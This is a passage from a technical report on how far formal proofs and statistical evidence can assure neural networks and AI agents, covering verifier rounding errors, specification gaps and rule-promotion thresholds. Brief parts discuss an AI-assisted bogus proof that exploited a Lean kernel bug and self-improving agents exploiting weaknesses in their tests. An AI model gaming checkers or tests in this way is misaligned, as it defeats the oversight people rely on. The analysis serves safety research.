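Other disagreements come from rounding. Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A network that adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts it should return 1 for the input 1, but it returns 0. A verifier that treats the arithmetic as exact would prove that the output is 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard showed that attackers can use such errors to find inputs that break a network's supposedly proven robustness.

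In the 2025 competition, the same problem affected counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues found some that violated a property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a small tolerance. With the tolerance, more counterexamples were accepted, so more proofs were scored as errors, as the table shows. Some of these proofs may have been correct, because a property can hold as written but fail when relaxed slightly, as Ladner and colleagues point out.

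The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification's limits on inputs exactly, and the organisers calculate its output with one fixed version of the software. If that output falls short of violating the property by 0.0001 or less, the tool still earns points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software rounds too. PyRAT is more thorough, accounting for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor.

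The network that runs may also differ from the one that was verified. Developers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes each weight slightly. Tumlin and colleagues therefore treat each weight as a small range of values and prove the property for every network within those ranges. They tested the method on 100 images of handwritten digits, allowing weight changes in one layer equivalent to 8-bit rounding. It proved the classification safe for 69 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The method does not model the integer arithmetic that such compressed networks often use, so the proof does not cover differences caused by that arithmetic. The proof also concerns a different function if the deployed software scales a sensor reading differently before passing it to the network.

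### From single decisions to collisions

The standard test case for input-output properties is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. The networks were meant to replace a very large lookup table. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five inputs that describe the encounter, and scores five possible instructions. The system selects the instruction with the lowest score.

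The Reluplex paper formulated ten properties of these networks. One is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original analysis proved many of the properties and found counterexamples to some. Runs took between seconds and days, and a few never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property.

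These proofs concern one decision at a time. The aircraft may still turn too late or change direction too often, even if the network gives a sensible instruction in every situation the properties describe. Bak and Tran examined the whole control loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction and another aircraft that flies in a straight line, but they still found encounters that ended in collisions. The networks imitate an early prototype, so this result does not apply to equipment that aviation authorities have approved.

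Tools for control loops usually start from a set of possible states and calculate bounds on the states the system can reach after each step. The bounds must be wide enough to contain every reachable state, and the excess width grows with each step, so they are useful only for a limited time. *ARCH26*, the proceedings of a 2026 workshop on control systems, reports a comparison of four such tools on 12 benchmarks.

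A different approach starts with a proof about the physical system and derives from it what the network must do in each state. An ordinary network verifier can then check this condition, and if it holds, the system stays safe for any length of time. As in the previous section, this is an inductive invariant, but here the network itself must satisfy the condition, rather than a program used in its place.

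### A drug-dosing controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. Every 12 hours the network receives the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. It has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 units.

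After a single dose, the concentration in their model rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose. Let K be the rise caused by one unit of the drug, c the concentration just before the dose, and f(c) the dose the network chooses. The condition is

c + K × f(c) ≤ the safe limit, for every c from 0 to the limit.

Suppose the limit is 20 units and every 100 mg raises the peak by 2 units. At a concentration of 14, the network's dose may be at most 300 mg. The exponential functions that describe absorption and elimination affect only the constant K. The condition is therefore linear in the network's output, so the verifier Marabou can check it. The check covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and a set range of white blood cell counts.

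Sirman and colleagues then used Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, to show that this condition keeps the concentration below the limit after any number of doses. The proof is by induction. When the next dose is due, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most K × f(c), which under the condition is small enough to keep the total below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

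Several gaps separate this theorem from a safe treatment, most of which Sirman and colleagues acknowledge:

- Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without a certificate that it could check. A bug in Marabou or in the software that connects the two could make the theorem false.
- The model treats the body as a single volume, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. It also assumes that patients swallow the drug, while doctors treat severe infections by drip because the gut absorbs very little of it.
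- The proof uses fixed values for how quickly a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. If these values are wrong for a particular patient, K is wrong too.
- The training data came from 50 simulated patients, and nobody evaluated how well the network treats infections.

The formal total also counts only the doses the controller gave, not any drug already in the patient's blood at the start. The same argument should cover that drug if its level only falls over time. More importantly, the theorem limits overdoses but does not require a useful dose, so a network that gave almost nothing would satisfy it while the infection went untreated.

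### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Branch and bound works with the network's numbers without using any explanation of how they produce its answers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers internally, might make shorter proofs possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short sequence. They tried to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible sequences.

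The simplest way to prove how the network behaves is to run it on every input. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, that means 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, and each further position multiplies the work by 64. The network has learned to pay more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most attention. A shorter proof can use this to put an upper limit on the error from each step without running every sequence.

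Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was the parts of the weights that no explanation covered. Each part looked like small noise, but a proof has to assume the worst case for each one, and the resulting errors add up. MIPS proved that an extracted program was correct, whereas these proofs are about the network itself. So far they cover only very simple networks and a task with a known right answer for every input.

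### What a robustness certificate covers

A proof of local robustness applies to one region around one input. Of Kaulen's classifiers, the one with the highest share of test images proved robust labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct even if every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Each proof is a theorem about one image, but the 66.0% is a statistic about the test set. Using it to predict the rate for new images requires assuming that they come from the same distribution.

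The regions are also small. A new photo of the same object usually differs by far more than two brightness steps in many pixels, so the original photo's certificate does not cover it. One VNN-COMP benchmark does describe a physical change, a camera moving in a room, but the camera moves only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

For the sentence classifiers mentioned earlier, researchers generated variations of each sentence and converted them to lists of numbers with a separate language model. They then drew the smallest box around the results and used verifiers to check whether the classifier provably gives every point in the box the same label. A rewording that the researchers did not generate may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model.

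An operator could run the verifier again on each new input, if there is time. This would show whether the network's answer is stable near that input, but not whether the answer is correct. If a network mistakes a photograph of a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a valid certificate may prove that it makes the same mistake for every image in the region around that photograph.

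## What a proof leaves out

Proofs about ordinary software also leave gaps, although verification is far more mature there than it is for neural networks. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk, and none were in the protocols that the developers had verified.

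A rule extracted from a learned pattern can fail in the same cases as the pattern. If the rule acts on the physical world, the model of its environment may also be wrong.

### Specifications that say too little

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) gives sorting as an example of real proof, writing that people trust a sorting algorithm because they can prove that the resulting list is always in order. But a program that returns an empty list for every input also meets that requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The usual specification also requires the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

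A more recent example is lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in the proof assistant Lean. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reproduces one of its main theorems. For any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The theorem guarantees that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. But it would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged. It covers only files that the library compressed, so it doesn't apply to a damaged or malicious file from somewhere else. The agents proved other properties of the compression code, which may cover what this theorem leaves out, so a reader has to look at all the theorems together to know what they guarantee.

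An LLM that writes a specification from an English description can make it too loose, so that wrong programs pass, or too strict, so that correct ones fail. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, measured both errors. With one attempt per task, the best model avoided both only about half the time. The models tested date from early 2025, so current ones may do much better.

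NOMOS found structural defects in more than a third of the rules that the LLM proposed for the airline. Errors of meaning are harder to count because any score for faithfulness depends on a reference that somebody wrote, and that person may have misread the text the same way the model did, as happened with the cabin upgrades.

Better proof tools don't fix this. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. She wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. For the sorting program, such a tool might show someone an empty list as the output for the input 3, 1, 2, so they can decide whether that is acceptable. This would probably catch many mistakes, but it is still testing, only of the specification instead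 of the program.

### A wrong model of the surroundings

The proof about the 100-litre water tank assumed that the open valve adds 20 litres a minute. If the valve wears out and lets in 45 litres a minute, a tank holding 59 litres overflows within a minute, because 59 plus 45 is 104. The controller still follows the verified rule, and the proof is still valid for a tank whose valve adds 20 litres a minute.

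An engineer can make the proof more tolerant by assuming only that the inflow is at most 40 litres a minute. A level below 60 then rises to less than 100, and any other level falls by 10, so the tank never overflows. This proof still holds if the valve lets in twice the intended amount. But it depends on the valve never letting in more than 40 litres a minute, which has to be established by measurement or from the width of the pipe.

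The vancomycin proof has the same kind of weakness because it uses fixed patient values, and so do many network verifiers because they assume exact arithmetic. The model can also leave something out entirely, such as rain getting into the tank, and no tolerance on the valve would correct for that.

### Turning raw events into symbols

A rule applies to symbols such as "external recipient", which other software has to produce from raw events. In VEPA, an LLM produces them, and the guarantee covers only the steps that follow.

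The lean-zip post describes a parsing failure in much simpler code. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then told Claude to attack the code. Claude mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. It made about 106 million runs in roughly 19 hours.

One of the two bugs it found was in lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorem covered. A ZIP archive's header gives the size of the compressed data that follows. The parser passed this number on without comparing it with the size of the file, so a 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes could make the program run out of memory. The ordinary unzip program checks the listed size first.

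The parser read the number correctly but mistakenly treated the sender's claim as a fact about the file. A mail agent could make the same mistake if an outsider wrote that the finance director had approved a transfer and the parser copied this into the authorisation field. The rulebook would then apply its conditions correctly to a false record.

Developers can prove that a parser for a ZIP header is correct because the format has a written definition. Nobody has an equally exact definition of the record a parser should extract from a free-text email, so the best available evidence of correctness is an error rate on labelled examples. That error rate belongs to the statistical part of the assurance.

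### Bugs in the trusted base

The other bug Claude found was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. It computes this sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, which overwrites adjacent memory. A crafted ZIP file could trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and no proof about lean-zip could have exposed it, because such proofs assume that the runtime works.

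Claude found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but this doesn't show how much the proofs contributed, because Lean's design rules out many memory errors even in programs without proofs. The post also cites a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. That comparison is more informative because the same tests reached both parts of one program.

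The most sensitive part of the trusted base is the kernel, which checks every step of a proof. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that let the kernel accept a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so anyone who could prove False could prove any theorem.

According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that might be fraudulent.

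The second bug was more serious. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* dates its discovery to 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained none of the placeholders that mark an unfinished proof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The notes for version 4.32.2, also from Lean (2026), confirm that even comparator did not catch this bug.

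One defence is to check each proof with a second program that somebody else wrote. The independent checker nanoda, for example, did not have the second bug. Two checkers are harder to fool than one, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 recommend no single safeguard for every case, since some of the bugs fixed in that release affect comparator unless people also use an external checker.

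Lean's developers have since fixed another bug, which affected Lean 4.33.1 and all earlier stable versions. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a bogus proof of the theorem as checked.

These bugs cast little doubt on proofs people wrote in good faith, because only unusual constructions trigger them. They matter more when an AI model searches for anything the checker will accept. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the British programme, argued that a trusted kernel is much harder for an AI to exploit than a set of tests, because the AI must prove its answer for every case. That still seems right, but the Collatz "disproof" shows an exploit is possible. Trivet, the system in which an LLM writes proofs about compiler changes, relies on Lean's kernel in this way.

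### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the result people usually have in mind when they say, as they sometimes do, that mathematics makes it impossible to verify AI. A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program outputs for each input, not on how it is written. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem is that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

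The proof relies on an older result, that no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. Imagine a checker that could always tell whether a program ever outputs "send". To find out whether some program P stops on input w, write a new program Q that does two things:

1. It runs P on w and throws away the result.
2. It outputs "send".

Q reaches the second step only if P stops, so we could use the checker's result on Q to determine whether P stops. No procedure can do that for every P, so the checker cannot exist. Similar constructions rule out checkers for the other non-trivial semantic properties.

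Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. It doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, such as a proof that a program that only outputs "refuse" never outputs "send". A sound checker is still possible if it gives up on some programs. When it does, the developer can often rewrite the program in a form the checker can handle.

The theorem also applies only to programming languages that can express any computation. The mail agent's rulebook has no loops and a finite number of possible records, so a computer can always settle questions about it. A neural network that takes a fixed number of input values, each stored in a fixed number of bits, also has finitely many possible inputs. Questions about a ReLU network on a bounded region are decidable even with exact arithmetic, as the previous section explained.

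This is little help in practice for an LLM. An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try. Verification is also hard because most of what an LLM should do has no specification.

An agent that can write and run its own code, with memory that can keep growing, comes closer to the programs that Rice's theorem covers. Predicting whether such an agent will ever try to send a confidential file may be impossible in general. But a gate that checks every message before it leaves doesn't need that prediction, because it blocks each message that meets the rule's condition, whatever the agent computes. The proof then depends on the rule, the parser and the claim that no message can bypass the gate.

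### An argument that nobody can certify alignment

In a paper that first appeared in March 2026, Agarwal makes a broader claim than Rice's theorem. She argues that a procedure for certifying AI alignment (that a system behaves as it should) over an unlimited range of inputs can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: soundness (it never certifies a misaligned system), completeness (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractability (its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system).

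Agarwal calls the first obstacle the semantic barrier. It is Rice's theorem for systems that can express any computation, and the 2017 NP-completeness result for ordinary ReLU networks. The 2017 result rules out a fast procedure that works for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. She acknowledges that deployed LLMs have limited context and precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them and her argument has to rest on the NP-completeness result.

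The second obstacle, the statistical barrier, applies when alignment depends on behaviour over the full range of inputs, so that for any finite set of tests, an aligned and a misaligned system can give identical answers. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for x above 0.04 and up to 0.06. If every test falls outside that range, a sound verifier must reject both systems, and it is incomplete because it rejects an aligned one.

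More tests narrow the uncertain range but never remove it. With n tests, some untested gap is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems falls in the middle of that gap, the verifier wrongly rejects the aligned systems, which fill half of the gap.

This is a sound argument about testing, but Agarwal applies it to every tractable verifier. Her definition gives the verifier the system itself, while her proof assumes the verifier sees only the system's answers. A verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05 and be right every time. The proofs in the previous section likewise used a network's weights to cover infinitely many inputs, so they didn't depend on samples. The statistical barrier therefore applies to people who can only query a model through an interface, and it doesn't settle what the model's developer could prove.

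The same problem affects Agarwal's claim that the two barriers are independent. She says the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP. But in that case, a verifier that read the weights could quickly settle every property in the 2017 result, including properties of infinitely many inputs.

The semantic barrier is also narrower than she suggests. She applies it to any non-trivial alignment property of a ReLU network, but some of these properties are easy to check. For example, running a network once shows whether it outputs at least 0.5 for the input 0. The 2017 result concerns the worst case, so a developer might still be able to design a network that is easy to verify.

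Agarwal also tested whether a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units always outputs at least 0.5 when both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval bound propagation proved this for parts of the input region covering up to 49% of its area, but failed on parts covering 64% or more. She presents this result as confirmation of her theorem. However, the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false on the full region. Interval bounds are also the loosest common method, and an exact verifier could probably have determined whether the property holds for such a small network.

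Agarwal's practical advice is more convincing than the impossibility claim. She wants anyone making a safety claim to state which inputs and property it covers, the remaining chance of error, and what it leaves out. This matters because even a perfect verifier would need an exact definition of alignment. Agarwal assumes one exists, but nobody has written one for most of what people want from an AI system.

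### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that proofs should nevertheless become the main basis for trusting powerful AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verified control programs described earlier have the same structure, which this proposal extends to problems such as power grids and DNA synthesis.

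Critics object that proofs are about symbols, and that we don't have a complete set of rules for the physical world. Engineers who model a bridge or a drone can estimate how likely it is to fail, but better mathematics doesn't turn that estimate into a guarantee. The critics cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to check the landing computer's software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Makers of self-driving cars also verify some of their software, but none of them offers a proof that its cars won't crash.

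The objection is strongest for biology. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the body's initial state.

Supporters reply that most of the proposals claim less than this objection assumes. One target is a DNA synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, and proving that it does so doesn't require simulating a body. Other proposed targets are computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a set area. The synthesiser's check is a realistic target for proof because comparing a sequence with a list is an operation on symbols. But the proof wouldn't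 cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or somebody who opens the machine and bypasses the check.

They also argue that proofs can accumulate. Chip designers proved a division circuit correct in seven and a half hours of computing time, and other designs can rely on that result without repeating the work. But complete chips are still too complex to verify, so designers test them with simulations on random inputs.

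A proof can also produce an estimate. Ammann describes specifications that put an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. The rule lists for grid robots had a guarantee of this kind, and the robots could still fail. Such a proof applies to the model, and people disagree about whether anyone can build a model whose errors stay within known limits. For the tank, knowing the pipe's width may be enough. Nobody has shown how to build such a model for the effects of an AI's actions on people, and on that point the critics currently have the better case.

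### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas described in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started in 2024 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded British agency. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

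ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025, it cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI models for the work. Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably learn the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that part went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who later replaced him as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

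ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the existing ones will run to completion. It moved its main focus to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code in Android devices. Dalrymple remains as a technical adviser. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theory projects as active and others as closed. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for cybersecurity proposals, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. The programme ends in 2027.

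The new focus suits formal verification. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The main difficulty was how much human work the proofs required, which AI may now reduce. A secure helicopter computer doesn't guarantee a safe flight, but people can specify software security much more exactly than flight safety.

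ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices, so the change should not be read as an admission that the critics were right about physical systems. Dalrymple has become less optimistic about timing. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he told the Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to show advanced AI is reliable will probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thinks the next best option is to control and limit the damage.

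## How much evidence justifies promoting or demoting a rule

Where nobody can write down the right decision for every case, an operator has to judge a rule by its track record. The operator must decide how long that record should be before promoting the rule, and what should lead to demoting it later.

### Ten runs, then fifty

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that handles tens of thousands of incidents a month in the company's cloud network. When a new kind of fault appears, an LLM agent investigates it, and a person approves any step that changes the network. The system then turns a successful run into a playbook, a stored procedure for that kind of fault. A hybrid playbook has fixed steps and uses the LLM only to interpret or classify information at certain points. A deterministic playbook is ordinary code that runs without an LLM.

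A playbook has to meet these default conditions for promotion, which an operator can change:

| Promotion | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Agent to hybrid | At least 10 successful runs, no safety violations, the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs, a pass on all automatically generated tests, and no recent override by a person |
| Hybrid to deterministic | At least 50 successful hybrid runs, at least 99% consistency in the LLM's classifications, rules that cover all the input variation seen so far, a pass on the full test suite without the LLM, and a person's review of the logic |

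At launch, essentially every run needed the agent. Eight months later, about 45% of runs were deterministic, 30% were hybrid and 25% still used the agent. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. The new mix is enough to explain that saving, because a hybrid run uses about a tenth as many tokens as an agent run and a deterministic run uses none. The average run should therefore cost 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.28 times as much as before, a drop of 72%.

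This is one employee's report on one company's system, and Malik acknowledges that the cost figures do not come from a controlled comparison. Cheaper models or easier incidents could also have lowered the cost. Malik reports that fewer than 5% of repairs were false positives, but this figure covers the whole platform, so it doesn't show whether deterministic playbooks make more or fewer mistakes than the agent runs they replaced.

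Malik also argues that promotion preserves or improves safety, because deterministic code is easier to reproduce, audit and check in advance. But the code also repeats any mistake it contains.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a rule fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

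p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A playbook that fails a quarter of the time has a 5.6% chance of passing ten runs in a row, so ten clean runs don't rule out a failure rate that high. If there were also two failures alongside the ten successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is higher still, at about 44%.

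The requirement of 99% consistency has a similar problem. If each of the 50 runs contains one classification, a single disagreement lowers consistency to 98%, so only a perfect record passes. But a perfect record over 50 runs shows only that the true consistency is probably above 94.2%, and it would take 299 runs without a disagreement to show that it is probably above 99%.

Malik's other conditions provide evidence that these calculations leave out. A reviewer who reads the final code may notice a fault that would appear only once in a thousand runs. The generated tests probably add less, because the system derives them from the same successful traces.

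The number of runs needed also depends on how much information each run provides. *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that promotes an action once the action has contributed to two different completed tasks and scored at least 0.7. An action with s confirmations and no failures scores (s + 1)/(s + 2). Two confirmations give 0.75, so the score requirement never delayed a promotion. Two tasks are enough if each completed task proves that the action was the only correct one, but that assumption would not hold if the tests were noisy.

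An operator can collect hundreds of runs before giving a rule any authority. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) defines a shadow mode, in which the system records an agent's output without delivering it, and a trial mode, in which people review every result. It recommends tracking measures such as overrides, incidents and agreement with human decisions. It sets no thresholds for promotion, because these depend on the field.

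### Choosing among many candidates

The bounds above apply to a rule chosen before anyone has seen its record. Extraction systems propose many rules and promote the ones with good records, which makes it more likely that a bad rule will be promoted because it did well by chance.

Suppose 100 candidate rules each fail 10% of the time. On average, about 35 will pass ten runs without a failure (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349), but only about 0.5 will pass fifty (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If the pool also contains 25 rules that never fail, the ten-run test promotes about 60 rules, of which 58% are bad, while the fifty-run test promotes about 25.5, of which 2% are bad. The good and bad rules that pass the ten-run test have identical records, so nobody could separate them by reviewing those runs.

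Agents that rewrite their own instructions face the same problem in every round. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small language models that answered school mathematics problems and kept any change to their instructions that raised their score on 40 test questions. In one experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. The models still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these did not improve accuracy on new questions.

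PACE replaces the simple comparison of scores with a betting game. The stake starts at 1. It grows by half when only the new version answers a question correctly and halves when only the old version does. The system accepts the change when the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the system checks the stake after every question and stops as soon as the result is favourable, which would invalidate an ordinary 95% bound.

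The limit applies to each change separately, so an agent that tries 100 useless changes may still accept five on average. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the expected share of bad changes among accepted changes. They tested their method, TRUST, on three benchmarks with two models. When the system kept every change that raised the score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were not real improvements, compared with 2.78% with TRUST.

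Gao and colleagues also tried two stricter methods, which limit the probability of accepting even one bad change in the whole series. One accepted no changes, and the other accepted three in 30 runs of 30 rounds each. Requiring near-certainty about every change can therefore prevent a system from changing.

TRUST's theorem gives a much weaker guarantee than the measured 2.78%. With the experiment's settings, it guarantees that on average at most 30% of accepted changes lower the true score by 10 percentage points or more. The guarantee also holds only if the correction for reusing the same test questions is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right size from data.

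These experiments concern changes to prompts and agent workflows, but the statistical problem is the same for deterministic rules. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also points out that an agent proposing its own changes may find ones that exploit weaknesses in the test. It is an open question whether limits on the error rate across a whole series of changes still hold in that case.

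### Evidence for each rule in a changing rulebook

VEPA, the safety filter that keeps revising its rulebook, combines a proof about the rulebook with a statistical test of each rule. It uses the eight-part records and the conflict check described in the first section. After each batch of events, it receives the correct decisions for some of them (half in the main experiments). An LLM then proposes changes to the rulebook, such as adding a rule or splitting one that is too broad. The verifier rejects any version with a malformed rule or a conflict and returns the errors to the LLM.

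Repairing one mistake in a rulebook can cause what Nguyen and colleagues call a regression, an event that the old rulebook decided correctly and the new one doesn't. VEPA tests each proposed rulebook on old events and gives it two scores from 0 to 1, one for repairing mistakes and one for preserving correct decisions. It chooses the rulebook whose lower score is highest, so a rulebook with scores of 0.80 and 0.85 beats one with 0.95 and 0.70. Regressions lower a rulebook's score but don't disqualify it. In a test on a mixture of three benchmarks, 3.8% of previously correct decisions became wrong with VEPA, compared with 8.5% for LiSA, a filter that stores its lessons in natural language.

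A new rule has no authority until the evidence supports it. Let s be the number of labelled events on which the rule agrees with the correct decision, c the number on which it disagrees, and q its unknown error rate. VEPA starts by treating every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the evidence, q follows the probability distribution Beta(1 + c, 1 + s). If there are no disagreements, the probability that q is at most u is

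1 − (1 − u)^(s+1).

VEPA activates a rule when a chosen quantile of this distribution is at most 5%. The experiments used the median, so a rule needed at least a 50% probability that its error rate was 5% or less. With no disagreements, this takes 13 supporting examples, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is 0.512. One disagreement raises the requirement to about 32 supporting examples, and two raise it to about 51. If later disagreements push the median above 5%, VEPA deactivates the rule until more supporting examples bring the median back down.

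This is a weak requirement. A rule with 13 clean examples still has a 49% chance of an error rate above 5%, even if the model's assumptions hold. Being 95% confident that the error rate is at most 5% would take 58 clean examples. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that the rulebook could grow quickly with little feedback.

VEPA credits a new rule with every past event it covers, including those the LLM used to write it. If the LLM saw 13 similar refusals and wrote a rule to fit them, the rule could become active before it had been tested on any new events. VEPA also repeats the test after every batch, which gives a bad rule more chances to pass. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. One remedy they suggest is to count only feedback that arrives after the rule is written, which would delay promotion.

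By the last round, the active rules covered about 80%, 89% and 88% of new events on the three benchmarks. On covered events, the F1 score was 0.81 on the first benchmark and 0.76 on the third, as reported earlier. If the covered events were split about evenly between "allow" and "refuse", as the benchmarks are, a score of 0.81 would mean roughly one wrong decision in five, far above the 5% limit, although every active rule had passed both the conflict check and the evidence test. The score includes earlier rounds, which may explain part of the gap, but reusing old examples as evidence probably contributed too.

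Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, counting any event that no rule covered as an error. F1 fell by 0.13 without the verifier and by 0.03 without the evidence test. Without the evidence test, more rules take effect, which should leave fewer events uncovered. The lower score therefore suggests that the extra rules produced enough wrong decisions to outweigh the gain in coverage.

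### Runs that are not independent

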